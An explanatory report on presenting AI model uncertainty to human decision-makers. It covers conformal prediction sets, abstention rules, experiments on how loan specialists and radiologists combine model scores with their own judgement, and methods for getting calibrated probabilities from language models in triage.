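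The "true level" in the first step is itself a judgement, because no test reveals it. The 90% is therefore a rate of agreement with the source of the labels. If the hospital uses the levels its nurses assigned, 90% of the sets will contain the level a nurse would have assigned, even if nurses under-triage. If it uses the care that patients went on to receive, as Sax and colleagues did, some of the levels will reflect events that nobody could have foreseen at the desk.

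### What the 90% is an average of

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sets could contain the true level for 855 of the 900 under 80 (95%) but only 45 of the 100 aged 80 or older (45%). The total would be 900, which still meets the guarantee.

The 90% also doesn't apply to each set individually. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example set containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level as meaning that the patient has B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this kind of reading, which resembles a common mistake about confidence intervals. A set that lists all five triage levels always contains the true one, so if 40% of patients get such a set and coverage is 90% overall, the sets for everyone else contain the true level only 83% of the time.

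A developer cannot promise 90% for every individual patient without assuming something about how alike patients with similar records are. The hospital may never have seen a patient's exact record before, and without such an assumption its other patients provide no evidence about this one, so the only safe list would include nearly every level. A hospital can instead promise 90% for each of several groups that it chooses in advance, by repeating the four steps separately on past patients from each group.

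The guarantee is also an average over the samples of past patients the hospital might have drawn. With 99 past patients, usually between 83% and 95% of future sets will contain the true level. With 999, the range is usually 88% to 92%. With only nine, the average is still 90%, but about one hospital in seven would fall below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small.

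### Why a set says little about a default

A prediction set is least useful for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a lender applies the same steps to 1,000 past loans. It had scored 500 at a 2% risk of default, of which ten defaulted, and 500 at 16%, of which 80 defaulted. The sets for new applicants depend on the coverage the lender chooses.

| Coverage | Applicant with a 2% risk | Applicant with a 16% risk |
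|---|---|---|
| 90% | Repays | Repays |
| 95% | Repays | Either |
| 99% | Either | Either |

With a 5% threshold, the lender should approve the first applicant and refuse the second. At 90% coverage, both applicants get "repays", because that answer is right for 910 of the 1,000 loans. At 99%, both get "either". The cut-off then comes from the 991st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to one of the ten borrowers who defaulted despite a 2% risk, so the sets include every answer with a probability of at least 2%. At 95% the sets differ, but the lender would have to know that "either" means "refuse". A set containing only "defaults" would require a risk above 84%, which hardly any mortgage applicant has. The calibrated scores of 2% and 16% were more useful than any of these sets.

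This may be one reason conformal prediction has rarely been used in clinical risk models built on tables of patient data, a gap noted in *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026). The reasons the paper gives are mixed data types, modest sample sizes and the need for results that clinicians can act on.

### Experiments with people

The best evidence that prediction sets help people comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid volunteers. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set.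 Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-answer lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with the lists. When the researchers enlarged the sets in that task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. They did not consistently make people faster.

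The model alone got 67% of the emotions right, so people would have done better by always accepting its first choice. For kinds of object that were hard for the model, such as bandages and batteries, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help. The volunteers were members of the public doing tasks that needed no training, and none of them saw the model's probabilities. The trial therefore shows that a set of varying length is better than a fixed list, but not that it is better than a probability or would help a triage nurse.

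*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a second series of pre-registered trials, which tested whether prediction sets help people equally with every group of cases. The trials compared no help with three kinds of set, one of which used a separate cut-off for each group to give every group the same coverage. Researchers had widely considered equal coverage the fair choice. Sets improved people's accuracy more on some groups than on others, and equal coverage widened the gap.

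Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people's accuracy depends mainly on the length of the list. If the model is worse at assessing patients over 80, it can reach 90% coverage for them only by listing more levels, and longer lists help less. They recommend giving groups sets of equal average length instead of equal coverage. But with a fixed model, shorter lists for older patients would leave out the true level more often. The trials counted all errors alike, whereas in triage, leaving out level 1 for a patient who is about to collapse is much worse than leaving out level 4 for someone with a sprain.

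### Choosing an action from a set

Hullman and colleagues mainly criticize prediction sets for not showing which of their members are more likely. In the triage table, the patients with abdominal pain and chest pain have the same set, levels 2 and 3, though the model gives level 2 a probability of 16% for one and 75% for the other. Without calibrated probabilities to compare with a threshold, a nurse who sees only the set needs some other rule, and no single rule is best for everyone.

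One way to use a prediction set is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this is the best policy for a cautious decision-maker who knows only the set and its coverage. In triage, it would mean treating the patients with abdominal pain, chest pain and dizziness all as level 2, which protects each of them but could soon fill the beds. Study participants have described looser strategies, such as checking whether their own answer is in the set. Hullman and colleagues do not conclude that sets are useless, since people may not make ideal use of probabilities either.

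Low thresholds for action create a more serious problem, because a set can leave out a condition that is likely enough to act on. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 70% probability of acid reflux, 24% of a strained muscle, 3% of a heart attack and 3% of something else. With the 15% cut-off, the set contains only reflux and muscle strain. It leaves out a heart attack, even though the 3% probability is above the 2% threshold for urgent care. Sets like this can still meet their target of containing the right diagnosis for 90% of patients.

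Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, try to fix this by adding a penalty when a prediction set would lead to a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a patient with melanoma. The penalty grows with the model's probability that the patient has a severe condition. They tested the method on public collections of medical images. On chest X-rays, 0.54% of severe cases would have received no action, compared with 4.68% under a similar method without the penalty. The average loss across all decisions, on a scale that clinicians helped to set, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always taking the safest action would have produced a loss of 2.94. Avoiding the worst errors therefore meant many more unnecessary interventions, though far fewer than treating every patient as severe.

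Li and Yu also would not certify an error rate below 5% for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because they had too few cases. Their method made no harmful errors on the 42 test images of it, but even in a single test, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.9%. They were testing many policies and groups at once, which increases the chance that one passes by luck, and correcting for this raised the limit to 21.6%. With the same correction, they would have needed about 200 cases without an error to certify a rate below 5%.

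Prediction sets may be most useful for deciding what to test next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when a cancer classifier's first choice was wrong, the set contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three possibilities that differed in the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which suggested a further laboratory test. The 79.7% is hard to judge without knowing how many answers the sets contained, since a set of every possible answer would always include the right one.

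### When the model should abstain

The right cut-off for abstaining depends on the burden and quality of human review. Under the same 2% threshold, a miss counts as 49 false alarms. If a senior nurse's review always reaches the right answer, it can be worth at most the expected loss from the better choice without it. That is 0.98 false alarms for a patient with a 2% risk, 0.5 for one with a 50% risk and 0.1 for one with a 0.2% risk. If the burden of a review counts as 0.6 false alarms, the model should refer patients with risks between about 1.2% and 40% to the nurse and handle the rest. If the reviewer would do no better than the model, the model should never abstain.

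Many systems use a simpler rule based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, define it for a probability p as

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software withholds every prediction between 11% and 89%. It would therefore withhold the prediction for a patient with a 40% risk, who clearly needs urgent care, and give one for a patient with a 3% risk, who is close to the decision threshold. This happens because entropy measures uncertainty about the outcome, while abstention should depend on uncertainty about the decision.

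Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used entropy to study the trade-off between staff workload and missed cases. They trained language models on hospital discharge summaries from one American medical centre to predict, among other things, which patients would die within seven days of going home. About 0.9% did. The training penalised confident mistakes and pulled each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among the 200 most similar patients. Wang and colleagues then sorted the patients by entropy, let the model handle the least uncertain ones, and counted the deaths it would have missed.

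Over most of the range, the method missed fewer deaths than standard training for the same reduction in workload, but better uncertainty estimates may not be the reason. Entropy rises with predicted risk below 50%, so for a rare event, sorting patients by uncertainty is almost the same as sorting them by risk. The method also ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.89 instead of 0.85, which would reduce missed deaths by itself. Its Brier score improved from 0.032 to 0.015, but giving every patient a 0.9% risk would have done better, at 0.009. The probabilities were still poor, probably because training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which inflated the predicted risks.

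Wang and colleagues also report a false reassurance rate, the share of patients with the bad outcome whose predicted risk and entropy were both below 0.1. Their method had the lowest rate in four of five tasks. But patients meet both conditions only if their predicted risk is below about 1.3%, so a model that gave everyone a 2% risk would have a rate of zero and be useless. The rate is useful only alongside the number of patients the model can handle.

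The thousand visits used earlier to explain calibration illustrate the trade-off. If the software sends the 800 patients with a 1% risk to the waiting room and staff review the other 200, it misses eight events. If it also sends the 150 patients with a 6% risk there, staff review only 50 people, but the misses rise to 17.

### Who gets passed on

Abstention rates can differ between groups when the model has less information about some of them. In the earlier lending example, applicants with full files scored either 2% or 26%, while everyone with a thin file scored 10%. With an entropy cut-off of 0.4, the software would abstain on every applicant with a thin file, but only on the third of applicants with full files who scored 26%.

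Sargeant and colleagues argue that this puts people with thin credit files at a disadvantage even if their loans are eventually approved, because they wait longer and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Research that Sargeant and colleagues review finds that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and can even lower accuracy for the groups the model already served worst.

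Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the loan officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. This gives the officer information that abstention would withhold, but the officer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model rated a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour groups that already had an advantage. A few people reliably improve on the model, but nobody has found a way to identify them in advance. Sargeant and colleagues analysed hypothetical cases and did not test the flag on loan officers, so it is unclear how much it would help.

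They assume that the reviewer cannot predict the outcome any better than the model. That is true if the loan officer reads the same thin file, but it may not be if the officer asks for more documents during the review. Passing the case on would then give the applicant a chance at a loan she would have been denied on the model's score alone.

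## What people do with a reported probability

A person usually makes the final decision, whether the model gives a probability, a prediction set or no answer. A nurse can see the patient and a loan officer can ask the applicant questions, so each may have information the model lacks. To use both sources, they have to combine the model's output with their own knowledge, and most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly.

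### Combining a score with what only a person knows

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients with chest pain a 10% risk of a heart attack, and ten of them are having one. The nurse notices that some of the patients look grey and sweaty, a sign that is not in the record. Six of the ten heart attack patients look like this, and so do 18 of the other 90. Of the 24 grey patients, six (25%) are having a heart attack, compared with four (about 5%) of the remaining 76. The nurse should therefore raise the 10% to 25% for a grey patient and lower it to about 5% for anyone else.

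The same update is easier with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The nurse multiplies the odds from the score by the likelihood ratio, which is the sign's frequency among people with the condition divided by its frequency among people without it. Here the odds are 1/9 and the ratio is 60%/20%, or 3, so the new odds are 3/9, a probability of 25%.

This works only if the model has not already used the sign. Suppose a fast pulse also has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the model's score of 10% already takes it into account. Without the pulse, the model would have given the patient odds of 1/27, or a probability of 3.6%. A nurse who sees the fast pulse and triples the odds again gets 25%, when the right answer is still 10%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

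A loan officer can make the same mistake. Suppose an applicant has a 4% risk of default, and the model has already counted a late payment on her file. The officer notices the late payment and doubles the odds from 1/24 to 1/12, which raises the estimated risk to 7.7%. The lender's threshold is 5%, so the officer refuses a loan that would have earned the lender an expected $600.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the harm from double counting when a person estimates a quantity from their own evidence and a model's:

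expected squared error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τs are the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of what everyone knew beforehand, the person's evidence and the model's evidence, and λ measures how much the errors in the person's and the model's evidence overlap. Suppose the precisions are 1, 4 and 4. A person who uses only one source has an expected error of 1/5, or 0.20. If the two sources have unrelated errors, using both cuts this to 1/9, or 0.11. If they are the same evidence read twice, λ is 1 and the error is 0.21, slightly worse than ignoring the model. With λ at 0.5 the error is 0.16, so a person can double count some of the evidence and still gain from the model.

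### Loan specialists and five ways of showing a score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether loan specialists do better when given less information than a full probability. They recruited about 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States with an average of 12 years in the field, and 149 finished.

Each specialist judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. An application showed the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. The specialists first estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, then approved or refused the loan. They earned 10 cents each time they approved someone who repaid or refused someone who did not. Because both errors cost the same, the right threshold for approval was a 50% chance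 of repayment.

After ten practice cases, every specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI. In another they saw the model's probability of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they saw only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. The specialists had information about how the model worked and how often it was right. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

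| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The raw probability | 69.8% |
| Yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists who saw the signal at 50% did 4 percentage points better than those who saw the raw probability and 6 points better than those without AI. They also took about three seconds less per application than those who saw the probability. Specialists who saw the probability did only 2 points better than those without AI, and chance could explain that difference. The signals at 30% and 70% did no better than the probability, so simplicity alone did not produce the gain at 50%.

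The gain is uncertain, although Dreyfuss and Hoong registered the main comparisons in advance. The 95% range for the 4-point advantage is roughly 1 to 7 points, and the advantage was 2.9 points after adjustment for which applications people happened to see. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time. Always following the model would have been right 82% of the time, about 8 points more often than the specialists were even with the best display.

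The 50% cut-off suits this experiment but not real lending. With the mortgage costs used earlier, where a default costs 19 times what a good loan earns, the cut-off would be a 95% chance of repayment. The 50% signal also improved results mainly by increasing approvals of applicants who went on to repay. In the experiment, each of these approvals counted as much as avoiding a default, but it would be worth much less to a mortgage lender.

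### Why less information helped

The specialists mostly approved applicants who they said were more than 50% likely to repay and refused the others, so the errors came from how they estimated that probability. They gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the model's score.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repayment, and the specialist's own estimate is 35%. The specialist has no information that the model lacks, so 55% is the better estimate and the loan should go ahead. A specialist who averages the two numbers gets 45% and refuses the loan. Now suppose the specialist sees only "yes, above 50" and knows that 80% of applicants with a "yes" repay. Averaging 35% and 80% gives 57.5%, so the specialist approves the loan. The coarse signal leads to the right decision here because it groups a marginal applicant with strong ones, which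 raises the specialist's average above 50%.

The grouping can also do harm. If an applicant's score is 95% and a specialist's estimate is 15%, the average is 55% with the raw score but 47.5% with the "yes", so the coarse signal turns a correct approval into a refusal. The net effect depends on how common each kind of case is, so Dreyfuss and Hoong treat it as a question for experiments.

Some general results have been proved. If people combine evidence perfectly, showing them the full score is best. If they don't, and the designer knows what each person thinks of each case, some yes-or-no signal always beats the full score. A designer who doesn't know this should put the cut-off close to the threshold the model would use if it decided alone, provided that small changes in the cut-off barely affect who follows the signal and that the people who follow it are similar to those who don't.

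The 50% signal looks especially good in this experiment because the specialists' own judgement added no predictive information. Dreyfuss and Hoong had trained the model on Home Credit's repayment records, and it used everything the specialists saw. Someone with nothing to add to the model's prediction needs only a "yes" at the right threshold, because scores of 55% and 95% lead to the same action.

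That stops being true once the person knows something the model doesn't. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant's employer is closing, which divides the odds of repayment by three. A 52% score should then fall to 27%, and a 95% score to 86%. The officer should refuse the first applicant and approve the second, but couldn't tell them apart if the model reported only "yes" for both. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that it will become rarer for people to know more than a model with access to all the data. This is plausible when the decision rests on a file of numbers, but less so when a nurse can look at the patient.

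The evidence for coarse signals is also mixed. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky with participants recruited online, coarsening a model's predictions was no better than showing them in full, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026), a theoretical paper with applications to medical reports and AI-assisted lending, finds that coarsening improves decisions in some cases but cannot achieve the best possible result in others.

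People also differ in which display suits them. Specialists with less experience were 8 points less accurate than the others without AI, and AI help closed about half of that gap. Given a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted the probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong's statistical model predicts that matching the cut-off to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points. They have registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test the idea.

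### Radiologists with information the model lacked

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied people who did know more than the model. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from a model called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

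No test can settle what every X-ray showed, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's probability with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the model's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the model's, but on average no closer to the panel's verdict. Seeing the clinical history cut the average gap between their estimates and the verdict by 4%, or less than one percentage point from a starting gap of about 22. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the model lacked, although it helped only slightly on this measure.

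The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The model's prediction helped when it was close to zero, meaning the abnormality was probably absent, and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly could not do worse on average after seeing another prediction, so the radiologists must have been combining it incorrectly.

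To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

log of final odds = b × log of the model's likelihood ratio + d × log of own odds

Ideally, the weights on the model's evidence (b) and the person's own reading (d) are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the model adds to what the person already knows. The radiologists gave the model too little weight relative to their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the model's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

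Automation neglect, or giving the model too little weight, would not by itself have made decisions worse than having no AI. People would still move in the right direction, just not far enough, so any decision they changed would be one they should have changed. Double counting the same evidence can take people past the right answer. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30%, and the model detects the same shadow and also reports 30%. Treating these as separate pieces of evidence raises the probability to 62%. Giving the model's evidence half its weight brings this down to 46%, still above the correct 30%.

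Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how a hospital should divide the work, counting the cost of both errors and the radiologist's time. For example, if a radiologist's reading costs $10 per X-ray and avoiding a missed abnormality is worth $1,000, a human reading is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one more miss per 100 X-rays than the model would alone. They found that the best arrangement sent most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Few cases went to a radiologist with the prediction, though many more would if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

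The radiologists worked on past cases and had only a short introduction to the model, so they might learn to use it better over months of practice. Most did not distrust it, since only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

### When people overrule the model

An override replaces the model's recommendation with the person's own decision. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides help only when the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a model is right about 820 of 1,000 loans. An officer who overrides 50 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, raises the number of correct decisions to 830. An officer who overrides 300, 100 of them wrong, lowers it to 720, despite catching more than three times as many of the model's errors.

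In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, an author of the research, describes a field experiment with loan officers that seems to fit this pattern. The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually the right choice. The gains came from the few cases in which officers corrected its mistakes, and officers who disagreed with it too often made worse decisions.

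The experiment varied whether officers could see the factors that the algorithm highlighted. Seeing them did not make officers disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. According to Lu, officers who saw the factors refused fewer applicants who would have repaid, without a significant rise in bad loans. The officers' corrections were most useful when the highlighted factors seemed to contradict each other.

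The interview gives no figures, so the size of the gains is unclear, and it is Lu's account of his own research. Still, people in this experiment, unlike those in the loan-specialist experiment, could add to the model's judgement because they could see signs of its mistakes.

Other evidence on overrides is less favourable, including the research that Sargeant and colleagues reviewed. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite studies in which risk scores did not improve judges' sentencing.

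Hospital records show how often doctors override a model, but they do not easily show whether the doctors were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of scans where it found no clot and 84% of scans where it found one.

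This difference does not prove that the radiologists were biased against positive findings. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot, and the AI detects 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 scans without one. Its negative findings are right 99% of the time and its positive findings only 67% of the time, so a perfect radiologist would reject a third of the positives. The radiologists rejected 30% of positive findings in the first year and a smaller share later. According to the paper, the rate could have fallen because they had learned when to trust the AI or because they had begun to accept its findings too easily.

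### Matching the model's confidence to the person's

Even a calibrated score can mislead someone who combines it with their own impression. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez therefore argue that a model's confidence should be calibrated and also align with the person's own confidence.

The next example has 400 patients. The model scored half of them at 10% and half at 20%, and the nurse was worried about half of them before seeing the score.

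| Model's score | Nurse worried | Nurse not worried | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 of 50 ill (30%) | 5 of 150 ill (3%) | 20 of 200 ill (10%) |
| 20% | 30 of 150 ill (20%) | 10 of 50 ill (20%) | 40 of 200 ill (20%) |

The last column shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. But among the patients who worry the nurse, those with the lower score are more likely to be ill. This could happen if the patients with a 20% score have abnormal vital signs, which the nurse has noticed and which are already reflected in the model's score, while the patients with a 10% score look ill in ways that are not in the record. If only one bed is free and the nurse is worried about two patients, one with each score, she should give it to the one with the lower score. Hardly anyone would do this, because people reasonably expect a higher score to mean a higher risk.

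Alignment rules out such reversals. Among cases that the person feels equally sure about, those with higher scores must have at least as high a risk. A hospital can achieve this by using the nurse's impression to define additional groups for multicalibration, which corrects a score separately within each group. The four cells would then have scores of 30%, 3%, 20% and 20%, and the nurse could rank patients by score.

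The nurse would have to record her impression before seeing the score, because the score could change it. The correction would also need enough past cases from nurses whose impressions mean roughly the same thing. If one nurse worries about half her patients and another about a tenth, their worries are different evidence, so the same correction will not suit both.

### Learning to judge probabilities from a model

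Seeing a model's probabilities can change how people later judge cases without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 novices who judged whether white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They then practised with an AI's prediction shown after each judgement, and finally judged 120 new images without feedback or AI.

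The AI was right about 94% of the time in all three groups, but each group saw its predictions in a different form. The first saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because it had learned from human probability judgements. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group with the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability error, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose in all three groups by about 3 percentage points from just under 70%, with no clear difference between them.

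At first, the novices gave probabilities that were far too extreme. Their calibration slope was about 0.29, which means that when they said 90%, the cell was a blast only about 65% of the time. After practice with the cautious AI, the slope rose to 0.55 and the 65% rose to about 77%, so their judgements were still too extreme, but much less so.

The recalibrated probabilities described the AI correctly but were a poor example for the novices. A model that is right 94% of the time should usually be nearly certain, whereas a person who is right 70% of the time should not. The novices who saw the cautious probabilities seem mostly to have learned to be less certain overall, with little sign that they learned which cells were difficult.

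This lesson would not necessarily help in triage. Half of the cells were blasts, so less extreme answers meant answers closer to 50%. If a nurse learned to halve the log-odds of every estimate, a patient with a 1% risk would get 9%, and nearly everyone would be above a 2% threshold. The experiment also tested novices without the AI, so it does not show that a hospital should display miscalibrated scores to clinicians who use them to make decisions. It does suggest that training software may need a different display from the software staff use at work.

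### Choosing between a probability, a yes-or-no signal and nothing

A yes-or-no signal has the best experimental support where the person has no extra information, every case has the same threshold, and the signal's cut-off is at that threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment met all three conditions. The model alone was more accurate, so it is unclear why a person should decide such cases at all, though the law or the lender's liability may require it. A lender with such a requirement has good reason to test a yes-or-no signal on its own staff, but one experiment with a 50% threshold is not enough to assume that the signal will work for mortgages.

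A full probability is better suited to people who know something the model does not, because they need a number to update. People also need one when the threshold changes, as it does for a nurse when beds fill up. These arguments are mainly theoretical. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists had extra information and full probabilities but still did no better on average. A probability is therefore useful only if people can combine it with what they know.

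Showing a probability alongside a recommendation may be better than showing it instead of one. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 members of the public to predict people's incomes, credit risk or school results. Participants who saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, who were much more accurate than those with no AI. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display showed a single probability or a range, or used a dial or a pattern of dots.

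These results probably overstate the benefit of the displays, because Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check that the uncertainty estimates were good before showing them. Real software cannot do that for a new applicant. The participants also had the same information as the model, and few were more accurate than it was. In the first experiment, two of the 150 people who saw only its prediction beat it, as did seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty.

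Withholding a model's prediction is best supported when the prediction is uncertain and a competent person can judge the case alone, as with the X-rays that CheXpert scored in the middle of its range. If only these predictions are hidden, though, a radiologist who knows the rule can infer from a blank screen that the prediction was uncertain, and may give that some weight.

A hospital could also ask for the person's estimate first and have software combine it with the model's, so that people don't have to do the arithmetic. This could work, judging by the formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 on the X-rays. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might change what they report if they know software will adjust it. A nurse who wants a patient seen might say 60% instead of 20%, and the formula would then have to be refitted to the new answers.

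To find out which display works, a hospital or lender needs to compare decisions by its staff alone, by the model alone, and by the staff with the model, on cases where the outcome is known. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes a method that uses these comparisons to separate two causes of poor results: staff not noticing that their evidence overlaps with the model's, and staff trusting the model too much or too little. Staff who double count evidence need to know which facts the model has already used, while staff who trust the model too little need to see how often it has been right.

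## Language models that advise patients and assess borrowers

About 16% of American adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Developers train the language models behind chatbots to produce text, not to predict one outcome as a risk score does, so anyone who wants a probability from them needs a method for getting it.

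### Asking for a number, reading the tokens, repeating the question

The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it for a number, but nothing forces that number to match how often the model is right. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It worked through 551 acute cases, taking a history and ordering tests, and got 84% of the diagnoses right. They wanted software to accept the diagnoses with the highest stated confidence and send the rest to a doctor. But the model gave more than 60% of the cases a confidence of either 1.0 or 0.95, so any useful cut-off fell inside a large group of tied cases. When they required 98% of the accepted diagnoses to be right, the share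 that the software could accept ranged from 40% to 60%, depending on how they broke the ties.

Stated confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who is 100% confident whenever they are right and 99% confident whenever they are wrong. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to classify sentences and rate their confidence. All three models' ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though less well than the models' accuracy would have allowed. On one task, Mistral used essentially two points of a five-point scale. A developer with enough cases with known answers can correct a scale like this by recalibrating it.

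Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A developer with access to these numbers can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". But the probabilities apply to wordings, and one diagnosis can have several. If a model gives "heart attack" 45%, "myocardial infarction" 35% and "acid reflux" 20%, it has put 80% on a heart attack, but someone who reads only the top answer will see 45%. In longer answers, routine phrases can affect the average probability more than the words that matter. When Qiu and colleagues accepted the half of the diagnoses with the highest average token probability, about 28 of 275 were wrong.

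The third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer stays the same. This worked much better for Qiu and colleagues, who ran each consultation five times. In the half of the cases with the most agreement, only 3 of 276 diagnoses were wrong. But repetition took five times as much computing, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Qiu and colleagues found this was a problem when important scan results were missing or the patients had unusual types of tumour.

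People often use all three methods to measure confidence in an answer, which differs from the risk of an outcome. Suppose an applicant has an 8% risk of default, and a lender asks a language model twenty times whether she will default. The model will probably answer "no" every time, because "no" is the best single answer. Counting the answers then gives a risk of 0%, and a lender that refuses loans above a 5% risk would wrongly approve this one. The lender has to ask for the probability of default and check those estimates against how many borrowers defaulted.

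### Five models and 135 decisions

CARE-Bench is a set of test cases in which a patient's story arrives in stages, and the model must choose an action at each stage. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 135 of these decision points, from 62 cases. At each one, the model divided a total probability of 100% among four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

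One of the five models was Jev, a commercial product designed to return probabilities over a list of actions. You and colleagues asked the others, which were general-purpose language models, to state four probabilities. They also calculated how well a fixed guess would do if it gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how often each of the four actions was correct in a separate set of cases.

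| | Right action | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Asked for information when needed, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 60.0% | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 55.6% | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 |
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 |
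| Fixed guess | 35.6% | 0.131 | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 |

For each action, an F1 score combines the share of the model's recommendations that were right with the share of the relevant cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average over the four actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. The Brier score here sums the squared errors on all four actions, and a model that always gave each action a 25% probability would score 0.75.

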